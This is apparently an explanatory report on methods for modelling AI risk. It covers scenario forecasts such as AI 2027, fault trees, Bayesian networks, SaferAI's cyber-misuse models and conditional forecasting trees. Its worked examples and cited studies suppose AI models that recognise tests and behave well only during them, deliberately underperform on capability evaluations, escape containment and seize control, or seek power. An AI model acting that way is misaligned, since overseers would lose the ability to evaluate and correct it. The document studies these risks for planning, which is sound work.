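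A detailed story can at least be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The 2021 story anticipated American export controls on chips, training runs costing over $100 million, and AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that the internet would break up into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The story as a whole was false, but a reader in 2021 would still have done well to take it seriously. People are more likely to go back to old stories that turned out well, though, so this record probably makes the method look better than it is.

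### What drops out of view

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes several drawbacks of detailed stories. A story does not show which parts its writers are sure of, because a plot with a percentage in every sentence would be unreadable. Writers may also overestimate how likely a future is because they have imagined it in such detail. According to the paper, the biggest risk is that people fix on one path and choose policies that work only there. To reduce this risk, it proposes writing many stories with different starting points and branch points. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, takes a similar approach, giving each of its year-by-year scenarios several possible endings.

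Others object to the medium itself. The newsletter jasmi.news reports Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang's view that *AI 2027* hides how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The plot partly supports them. A protest of 10,000 people in Washington, subpoenas from Congress and European leaders' demands for a pause all help to bring about the committee, but only the committee's decision changes the ending. Most readers will never sit on such a committee, and the story gives them little idea of what they could do.

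*Why do we need social singularity?* makes the related argument that stories in which people lose control to AI gradually and without a fight include the social reactions that worsen the danger but leave out those that would limit it. The paper proposes building AI futures from the ways societies respond to technology. People interpret events and act on their interpretations, movements provoke counter-movements, early choices become hard to reverse, countries diverge, and users grow attached to machines or recoil from them. Any of these can change the direction of a trend, so a future that looks like a single path becomes a set of branching ones.

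The paper argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it will and withdraw their money. A famous forecast like *AI 2027* may therefore help push the world onto a different path from the one it describes. The proposal also makes trees larger. Treating each of the five kinds of response as a single yes/no question would multiply the number of paths by 32.

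### The forecast moved and the story stayed put

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began but had moved later by publication. The team kept the 2027 date because moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Their forecasts have since moved both earlier and later.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year, with medians somewhat later |
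| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and he gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |

Under the definition in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A similar test for research staff defines the superhuman AI researcher. The small change in August came with a new method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

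The large change in November had a different cause. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the story. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A planner could reasonably have set *AI 2027* aside in late 2025, because its own lead author then expected later dates, but would have needed to return to it a year later.

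### Narrating a typical run

A quantitative model can supply the range of futures that a single story lacks. The method has four steps:

1. Write equations for the main quantities, such as computing power and the speed of research, and give each uncertain number a range of values.
2. Have a computer draw a value from each range and run the history forward, then repeat this thousands of times. Each run is one complete path. Likely kinds of path turn up often and unlikely ones rarely, and nobody has to draw the tree.
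3. Discard the runs that conflict with what has happened since.
4. Choose a run near the middle on whatever matters to the decision, write it up as a story, and show the spread of the other runs beside it.

The runs include chance events at their proper rate, so they avoid the problem Lifland describes. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, about two-thirds of three-year runs would contain at least one, so a typical story probably would too.

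*AI 2027* followed this recipe only in part. Its forecasts of computing power came early and went straight into the plot, but its models of dates came later and mostly explained choices the team had already made. The website also had an incorrect graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Anyone using the graph to judge whether the story was on track would have wrongly concluded that progress was well behind.

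The November update carried out the third step. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was already multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, and in those runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 for the previous May. These results deserve some caution because, three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, which would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs. Runs that unlikely may fit the evidence for the wrong reasons, and the team is looking for what the model got wrong.

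Committees and protest movements are hard to model with equations, so the project has people play a game instead. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, which the staff have run more than 30 times. It starts at April 2027 in the story, the last point that they consider anywhere close to a robust prediction. Some games end with the government leaving power to the leading company, some with the AI following human intentions, some with China invading Taiwan, and a few with a third world war. The games can't establish the probability of any ending, because there have been too few and the players have all accepted the opening situation. But cyberattacks happen in every game, so a government has reason to prepare for them whichever ending it thinks most likely. This holds even if cyberattacks are hard to avoid in a game that opens with stolen AI.

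## How do fault trees and networks put numbers on an AI danger?

Nobody can use the AI Futures Project's games to work out how likely a serious cyberattack is. Engineers have the same problem with accidents too rare for them to estimate the probability from past cases. They usually start from the accident, list the smaller failures that could combine to cause it, and calculate the accident's probability from the probabilities of those failures.

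The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first used probabilistic risk assessment on a large scale in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Reactor cores had hardly ever melted, but pumps, valves and operators failed often enough for analysts to measure. The analysts used fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system in an event tree would fail when needed. This method is harder to apply to AI because analysts have to list in advance how the system can fail, and nobody has such a list for an AI that does many kinds of work in many settings.

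### AND gates, OR gates and cut sets

A fault tree joins causes to effects with logic gates. Suppose a regulator worries that an AI model with a dangerous flaw will reach the public. She considers five events and gives them these invented probabilities:

- training leaves a dangerous flaw in the model: 10%
- the company's testers never check for that flaw: 20%
- the model recognises tests and behaves well during them: 10%
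- an outside reviewer misses the flaw: 50%
- someone leaks the model before the review: 5%

An OR gate stands for an effect that needs only one of its causes. The effect's probability is one minus the product of the chances that each cause fails to happen. The company's own tests miss the flaw if the testers never check for it (20%) or the model recognises the tests (10%), so the chance of a miss is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90), or 28%. Adding 20% and 10% would give 30%, which is too high because it counts twice the 2% of cases in which both happen.

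An AND gate represents an effect that needs all its causes, so its probability is the product of theirs. The chance that the flaw gets past both the company and the reviewer is 0.28 × 0.50, or 14%. A leak, which has a 5% chance, bypasses both checks, so another OR gate combines the two probabilities to give 1 − (0.86 × 0.95), or 18.3%. These failures matter only if the model has the flaw, so a last AND gate multiplies by the 10% chance that it does, giving 0.10 × 0.183, or 1.83%. Each step assumes that the causes are independent of one another.

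A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the accident, so that taking away any one of them would prevent it. This tree has three:

- the flaw exists, the testers never check for it, and the reviewer misses it (1.0%)
- the flaw exists, the model recognises the tests, and the reviewer misses it (0.5%)
- the flaw exists and someone leaks the model (0.5%)

The five events have 32 possible combinations of yes and no, and a flawed model reaches the public in 11 of them. The three cut sets cover all 11 and can help in deciding where to act. The flaw belongs to every set, so halving its probability halves the total. Perfect security against leaks would remove one set and lower the total only from 1.83% to 1.4%. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to decide which parts of a danger to put numbers on first.

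### A fault tree for superintelligence

An early use of the method on AI came from two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, worked back from a disaster in which an AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans and then seizes control. They placed six conditions under AND gates:

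- such an AI is physically possible and within human ability to create
- somebody builds the AI that starts the process
- attempts to contain it fail
- attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it does not develop safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones

At this level the tree has one cut set with six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the disaster. Barrett and Baum also attached possible remedies to the tree, using an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with added boxes for decisions. Even without numbers, the diagram shows that building restrictions into the AI, enhancing human abilities and using other AIs as enforcers all work on the same condition, the failure of containment, so funding all three would still address only one of the six conditions.

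Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Multiplying six rough guesses could also have been misleading, since the conditions are probably linked. For example, an AI clever enough to escape containment is probably harder to deter. The tree also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't involve a self-improving AI, including people's misuse of an ordinary one.

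### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further with numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, which they developed for cyberattacks by people who use AI:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
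3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident records and published statistics.
4. Choose a measurable sign of AI ability for each quantity, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and combine them into a spread of possible yearly damage.

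The quantities in step 2 multiply. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would do $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $101 million. A company that tested only whether AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed would miss most of that increase.

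### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its attacker, target and method. They use five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable governments, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack, which makes 560 combinations. This resembles the morphological analysis that scenario planners use, but planners keep the scenarios that differ most from one another, while Murray and colleagues keep the attacks that probably do the most damage and that AI is likely to affect.

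In the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) first group the sectors into four broad kinds of target. They also replace the list of attack types, some of which cover only one stage of an attack, with fuller descriptions. They then apply four rules:

- Prefer attacks that have been common in the past.
- Remove unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems.
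- Keep only attacks that AI is likely to make more frequent, more successful or possible against stronger targets.
- Merge near-duplicates.

Nine scenarios remained after several rounds of advice from four security experts. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target, which lets the researchers test whether AI helps attackers take on bigger victims.

The first rule tends to remove scenarios in which an AI agent attacks a new kind of target in a new way, because such attacks have no history. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it may be acceptable for forecasts of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the danger in that time. They made that argument in December 2025, so the list is now due for revision.

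A rival approach keeps more of the combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025, go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world one by one and ask what harm each could cause. This is less likely to miss a new danger, but according to Murray and colleagues, it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### When to stop splitting a step

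An analyst can break a chosen scenario into ever smaller steps and estimate the chance of success at each one. Smaller steps make it easier to see where a defence would help most and to match each step to a test of AI ability. But they take more work and can make the final estimate worse. An expert may have a good idea of how often skilled attackers get into a certain kind of network without knowing how they do it. If the analyst asks about three methods instead, the answers leave out every other method. The experts may also picture different attacks, so that the combined estimate describes an attack none of them had in mind.

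Murray and colleagues therefore use five rules:

- Split a step until an expert can estimate each part and every way AI could help is visible.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different route.
- Leave out steps that help the attacker but are not essential.
- Leave out steps that would count the same failure twice.
- Do not split a step if choosing the parts would add more error than asking about the whole. This often happens when there are records of how often a step succeeds but not of how.

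The second and third rules do most to keep the tree small. Ten yes/no steps would normally produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. If the attack ends as soon as any step fails, there are only 11 endings, one for each possible failure and one for success, and the analyst needs ten probabilities. This makes the tree less realistic because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, attackers change tactics when something doesn't work, sometimes within hours.

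To save effort, the researchers in the companion paper do not estimate how much AI would help with a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without it. Even raising that step's success rate to 100% would multiply the final answer by no more than 1.18, whereas a step that succeeds 5% of the time could in principle become 20 times as likely to succeed.

Even with these savings, the work is slow. In one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, then repeat all 50 estimates after a group discussion. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part.

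### What the cyberattack models found

Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers had a language model answer as five imaginary security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025 than when AI gave them no real help. It rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve all their benchmark tasks. Neither novices nor experts consistently gained more from AI. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more successful attacks or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

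The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. In the one scenario both groups estimated, the human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for individual steps, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave answers up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth.

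Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, which involve espionage by governments and extortion of large companies. The simulated experts said this was because current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. The original estimates included a small chance of very large values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average even where their best guess barely changed.

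Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published them so that critics could identify the estimates they dispute, which nobody can do with a statement that AI "significantly" increases a danger. To test one of their safeguards, they gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a deliberately false estimate is probably easier to spot than an honest mistake.

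### No allowance for causes nobody listed

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success with a Bayesian network. The gates in such a network normally include a leak term, the chance that the effect happens through a cause nobody listed. It does the same job as the remainder branch of a scenario tree. The most important simplification the researchers acknowledge is setting this term to zero, although they do not claim to have found every route an attacker could take.

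A leak term can change the estimate a lot when the listed causes are unlikely. If the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model reaches the public in some way she hasn't considered, her estimate rises from 1.83% to 2.8%. If the listed causes had come to only 0.1%, the same 1% would have multiplied the estimate by eleven. There is no record from which to estimate a leak term for AI, and people tend to underestimate causes that a diagram omits. But leaving the term out sets it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

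Murray and colleagues also treat most quantities as independent once they have specified the scenario and the AI's ability. They ignore, for example, that more people will probably attempt a type of attack if it succeeds more often. They account for experts' uncertainty about average damage, but not for the full variation in damage between attacks. They think this probably makes the estimated total too low where a few attacks do most of the harm.

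### How a network shares what a tree repeats

The six-question tree about the future of AI repeats its last question, about public reaction, 243 times. If that reaction depends only on how quickly employers adopt AI, a Bayesian network contains the question once, with a three-row probability table that applies to every path.

Networks can also represent a common cause, which a simple fault tree handles badly. The regulator's tree treats the company's tests and the outside review as independent, but a model that recognises the company's tests would probably recognise the reviewer's too. Suppose such a model always fools both checks. The regulator can add "the model recognises tests" to her network as a common parent, with arrows to both checks.

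She keeps the company's 28% chance of missing the flaw and the reviewer's 50%. For the reviewer's overall figure to stay at 50%, the reviewer must miss the flaw 44.4% of the time when the model does not recognise tests. The chance that both checks miss the flaw is then

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20 × 0.444) = 18%

It was 14% under independence. The chance that a flawed model reaches the public rises from 1.83% to 2.21%, although neither check has become less reliable. The cut sets also change, because a flaw and a model that recognises tests are now enough without a separate mistake by the reviewer. This route's probability doubles from 0.5% to 1%, making it the most likely of the three. A regulator who trusted the first version would have worked on gaps in the company's checklist, when designing tests that a model can't recognise was more urgent.

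The network also lets the regulator reason from results back to causes. If a flawed model turns out to have passed both checks, the chance that it recognises tests rises from 10% to 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or 56%. The regulator would then have good reason to distrust other results from the same tests.

Murray and colleagues expect a cause of this kind to matter greatly in real models. Their estimates all rely on tests of AI ability, so if the testers did not try hard enough, or the AI deliberately performed badly, every scenario would understate the danger. They think adding this possibility to their networks would matter more than any other single estimate, but they have not yet done so.

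Their current networks are also simpler than the name suggests. Each step's estimate assumes that the previous step succeeded, which is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds but not to work backwards from one step to another, as the regulator did.

### Tables that grow like trees

A network can still become unmanageable, because a variable's table grows exponentially with the number of variables that directly affect it. With ten yes/no causes, the table has 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues list this growth and the difficulty of getting good estimates to fill the tables among the main limits of networks for AI.

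A noisy-OR gate is one remedy. An ordinary OR gate assumes that any cause that occurs is certain to produce the effect. In a noisy-OR gate, each cause has its own chance of producing it, and the analyst combines them with the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where the product includes only the causes that are present. Suppose three causes would produce an effect 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the leak is 5%. If all three are present, the probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90), or 52%. If none are, it is 5%. With ten causes, an expert would have to supply only 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

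The shortcut works only if each cause acts separately and none blocks another. An AND gate better suits a criminal's skill and motive, since neither does much harm without the other. Murray and colleagues also use a "choice" gate for alternatives that exclude each other. A burglar who can try two doors, with a 30% chance at one and 20% at the other, gets in 44% of the time. If an alarm limits him to one door and he picks at random, his chance is 25%.

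Networks also represent time poorly. Their arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. An analyst can work around this by drawing a separate copy of each variable for every month or year, but each copy needs its own estimates.

### Two maps of the argument about AI

Researchers have also used trees and networks to find out why people disagree. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, whose report Clarke, Cottier and colleagues published in 2022, linked the main disputed questions about advanced AI in one model. These included how machines might reach human-level ability, how suddenly they might improve after that, whether they might acquire goals their makers did not intend, and which kinds of safety research would help. A user can enter probabilities, change one, and follow the effect through the rest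 of the model. The model is more useful for exploring disagreements than for forecasting, partly because a user has to form a view on so many technical questions before it produces a number.

*We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues at the research programme AI Safety Camp 2026, takes the opposite approach, offering an online tree with only four splits. Users enter their own probabilities, because published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. The splits are whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, whether the danger comes from one dominant AI or several, whether a single dominant AI understands the danger, and whether it expects the catastrophe it causes. Each split after the first divides only one branch of the previous split, so the tree has five endings instead of 16. A user enters nine probabilities,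 one for each split and one for the chance of catastrophe at each ending.

The tree adds the contributions of separate routes, so it shows how much each disagreement matters. In one example, two people put the chance of catastrophe, if there are several AIs, at 10% and 15%. If the first person accepted the second's figure, her overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that she thinks the "several AIs" branch is 44% likely. Agreeing on one branch can also widen the gap between two people's overall estimates. Suppose one person's overall estimate is 60% and another's is 40%. The first considers a particular branch 50% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe on it at 20%, while the second puts it at 30%. If the first adopts the 30% figure, her total rises to 65% and the gap widens from 20 points to 25.

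While drawing the tree, its makers noticed a possibility they had mostly overlooked, that a powerful AI with good intentions might cause a catastrophe by mistake. But they chose questions that people with very different views could accept as logically sound, and those aren't always the questions people care about. Some readers complained that it seemed irrelevant whether the AI understands the danger. Others wanted questions about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling advanced systems and the chance of a treaty. These omissions matter to a government, which can negotiate a treaty or fund safety research but can do little about whether a future AI expects the harm it causes.

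### Ten pairs or forty-five

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on such models with 22 experts in AI safety, security, risk modelling and governance. Murray co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from people who build the models.

One criticism is that most current models assume their quantities are all uncorrelated, although an AI that is good at one part of a task is probably good at related parts. A model with *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five quantities make ten pairs and ten quantities make 45.

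Assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. If a scenario needs five steps that each have a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is 3% if they are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. If it needs only one of five routes to work, and each has a 10% chance, the chance is 41% if the routes are independent and 10% if they all work or fail together. Positive correlation therefore makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed and a set of alternatives less likely to.

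Analysts can rarely estimate all 45 correlations. They can reduce the problem by asking for each probability on the assumption that earlier steps succeeded, as Murray and colleagues do, or by adding a common cause. But a common cause requires new numbers, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these may be too uncertain to be worth adding.

Several of the experts doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. Fine detail can give what Jackson and colleagues call "a false sense of accuracy". A chart with 60 boxes looks more thorough than one with six, but if most of its probabilities are guesses, slightly changing a few of them can alter the result considerably. When evidence is limited, a simpler model often produces more stable results that are easier to understand. The experts suggested aiming for the right order of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues do by putting probabilities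 in broad bands. Splitting a box is still useful when the parts call for different remedies, as they did when the regulator separated a model that recognises tests from a gap in the tests.

### Several simple models

The workshop leaned towards building several models of the same danger, for two reasons.

Different decisions need different models, and a model built for two purposes may serve neither well. A regulator checking whether a danger has passed a legal limit needs a model that is clear around that limit. A security team choosing between defences needs one that shows how each defence would interrupt an attack.

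Comparing models also shows which conclusions depend on one modeller's choices. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record, but comparing them is still useful. Two models might put yearly damage at $50 million and $500 million and still rank the same three defences in the same order, in which case a security team could act on the ranking straight away. If the rankings differed, the team would know to look for the assumption responsible.

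Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they rely on different experts and different data. Two models that use the same benchmark, or take estimates from the same language model, may agree because they contain the same mistake.

Even several models together may cover only part of the danger, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound is enough for some decisions. Suppose a government will restrict an AI system if it is likely to add more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. If nine scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, the government can act without modelling a tenth. If they add up to $300 million, it still doesn't know whether the system is below the limit.

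## How do conditional trees choose which questions to ask?

A fault tree needs a probability for every cause the analyst includes. A conditional tree starts with a single forecast and gains a question only if the answer would probably change that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. As McCaslin and colleagues describe it, the work went in six steps:

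1. State the final question precisely enough that anyone could later say whether the event had happened. Here it was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.
2. Ask an expert how likely that is, then ask what could happen by some nearer date that would change the answer most. The expert must think the event at least 10% likely.
3. Have the expert pick the best of these events and say how likely the final outcome would be if it happened. Then suppose it has happened and repeat the exercise for a later date.
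4. Turn each event into a yes/no question that will have a clear answer.
5. Ask forecasters how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened.
6. Rank the questions by value of information and build the tree from the top few.

The interviews took about an hour each, including ten minutes to explain the method. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. Interviewees usually followed one path of worsening news, often through 2030, 2050 and 2070. They tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events more readily than milder, more likely ones.

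Step 4 required a team of question writers. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives. The writers turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country would do one of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. When the answer to a question looked almost certain, they moved a threshold or dropped a condition, because people learn little from an answer they already expect.

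### Scoring a question

Value of information here means how much a forecaster expects an answer to change her belief about the final outcome. (The term can also mean how much an answer would improve a decision, which may put the same questions in a different order.) If U is the final outcome and c is the event, the formula is

value = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

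D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new belief lies from an old one:

D(new, old) = new × log₂(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The result is in bits, and it is zero if the belief doesn't move. The same change in percentage points counts for more near 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 10% counts almost 19 times as much as a rise from 50% to 59.9%, though both are 9.9 points.

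One forecaster in the study put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lock-out at 0.5%. If the lock-out happened, this forecaster would raise the chance of extinction to 10%.

The formula also uses the chance of extinction if the lock-out does not happen, which follows from the other three numbers. Futures with the lock-out contribute 0.005 × 0.10, or 0.05%, to the total extinction risk of 0.1%. The other 0.05% comes from the 99.5% of futures without the lock-out, so the chance of extinction in those futures is also about 0.05%.

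- If the lock-out happens, D is 0.10 × log₂(100) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.999) = 0.6644 − 0.1355 = 0.5289 bits.
- If it doesn't, the same sum gives 0.00022 bits.
- The value is (0.005 × 0.5289) + (0.995 × 0.00022) = 0.00286 bits.

That number is tiny because a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of the answer has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the value of a question that would settle the matter, which for this forecaster is 0.0114 bits. The lock-out question reaches 25% of that maximum, meaning that the forecaster expects its answer to remove a quarter of the uncertainty.

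### Nine times better than popular questions

The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term forecasts. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters who thought extinction from AI was unlikely then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used those quick answers, among other things, to choose which questions to spend about 20 minutes on. The superforecasters gave full ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, and four to six of them rated each one.

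The scores below are average percentages of the maximum.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, elections or free movement | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
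| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI is both highly capable and shows good signs of sharing human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (a popular platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the evidence is weaker (p = .10).

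The result depends on very few people. The 25% in the worked example came from one of the eight superforecasters, and without that answer the lock-out question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The average for all the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to roughly 0.8%, still about six times the figure for the popular questions. One person's strong opinion also put the million-deaths question at the top of the table.

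The comparison also slightly favored the interview questions. The superforecasters' quick answers had helped select them, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and people often find a question interesting for its own sake. The worried experts rated only two platform questions, so nobody knows whether the factor of nine would hold for them. They rated one of the two, on machines matching human intelligence, higher than most of the interview questions.

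Even the best question removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. On average, they gave extinction a 0.25% chance. For someone with that forecast, a question about an event that was 10% likely and necessary for extinction would remove about 33%, but nobody found such an event.

Quick judgements were a poor way to filter questions. For questions about 2030, scores from the one-minute round had almost no correlation with scores from the careful round (0.03). All the superforecasters who rated the revenue question in the quick round gave it zero, and it later came second among the 2030 questions. The person behind the 25% had given the lock-out question 1.8% the first time. The researchers also relied on colleagues who knew the experts' views to guess which questions the experts would like, and that worked no better. A 2030 question drawn at random from the bottom half of the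 list came second when the experts themselves rated it. Some of the 62 interview questions that never got a full rating may therefore be better than the 13 that did.

The scores also depend on forecasters' predictions of their own future beliefs, which may be wrong. Most of the questions will not have answers until 2030 or later, and the researchers suggest surveying the forecasters again then to see whether their beliefs changed as predicted. Several forecasters struggled with conditional questions even in the survey. At first their answers implied that extinction following a particular event was more likely than extinction by any route, which is the conjunction fallacy again. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted the forecasters for new ones.

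The process took more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully worded questions and hours of forecasting. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing up only one or two questions per interview next time.

### Why the tree stays small

A full tree of 75 yes/no questions would have more than 10²² paths. Scoring the questions separately takes only 151 numbers. There are two for each question, the chance of the event and the chance of the final outcome given the event, plus one overall estimate of the outcome's chance. A 76th question would add two more numbers instead of doubling the tree.

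Questions that score low are left out of the tree. The formula multiplies each change in belief by the chance that it will happen, so an improbable event usually scores little, and a probable event that would not change the forecast scores nothing. The superforecasters thought an AI arms race between several rivals was 39% likely by 2030, but on average it would not have changed their estimate of extinction, and the question scored only 0.26%. A tree built to track extinction risk would therefore leave out an arms race, even though it would surely be a major branch in any tree describing the next decade.

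Only four questions made the superforecasters' tree: the lock-out, the million deaths, the power-seeking AI, and whether experts come to believe that small groups will be able to make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. Seven superforecasters then estimated the probability of all 16 combinations of answers, and the chance of extinction in each. If all four events happened, their estimate would be 10.7 times its current level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times. A simplified version with four paths keeps only the pathogen and million-deaths questions. Both events happen on one path, which has a 2.8% chance, and there the estimate rises from 0.94% to 6.2%. (The starting figure was higher than the earlier 0.25% mainly because two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates between surveys.)

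The 16 combinations show where the growth comes back. Rating every combination of all 13 interview questions would have meant 8,192 of them.

### Rare events and missed pairs

Ranking questions by expected change in belief can give a low rank to a question about an unlikely event, even if that event would settle the matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and is comparing two questions. The first is about an event with a 0.1% chance that would make the disaster certain. The second is about an event with a 50% chance that would raise her estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The first question scores 0.7% of the maximum and the second scores 4.5%.

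That order makes sense for a list of things to watch, since the rare event she would be watching for almost certainly won't happen. It makes less sense for a list of emergencies to prepare for. A rare event can still score well. The lock-out had only a 0.5% chance but scored 25%, because it accounted for half of the forecaster's total risk, while the rare event in the invented example accounts for a hundredth of hers. Step 2 also excludes any event the expert thinks is less than 10% likely before anyone scores it. The institute has suggested a separate search for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's opinion.

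Scoring questions one at a time can also miss combinations. For example, two rival countries might each have an independent 50% chance of building a reliable defence against AI cyberattacks. A forecaster thinks war is 18% likely if only one succeeds, because the protected country may be tempted to strike, and 2% likely if both succeed or both fail. Learning about only one country leaves her estimate at 10%, so the question about each country scores zero. Learning both answers would score 12% of the maximum, but a ranking of single questions would drop both.

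Real cases are seldom so neat, but partial versions are probably common. The opposite mistake is to keep two high-scoring questions that give the forecaster nearly the same information. In the interviews, experts could join events with "and" or "or", which dealt with some of this, and ten of the 25 questions about whether AI shares human aims combined two themes. The survey of 16 combinations could catch overlaps, but it covered only questions that had already done well alone.

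### Looking for the questions behind a disagreement

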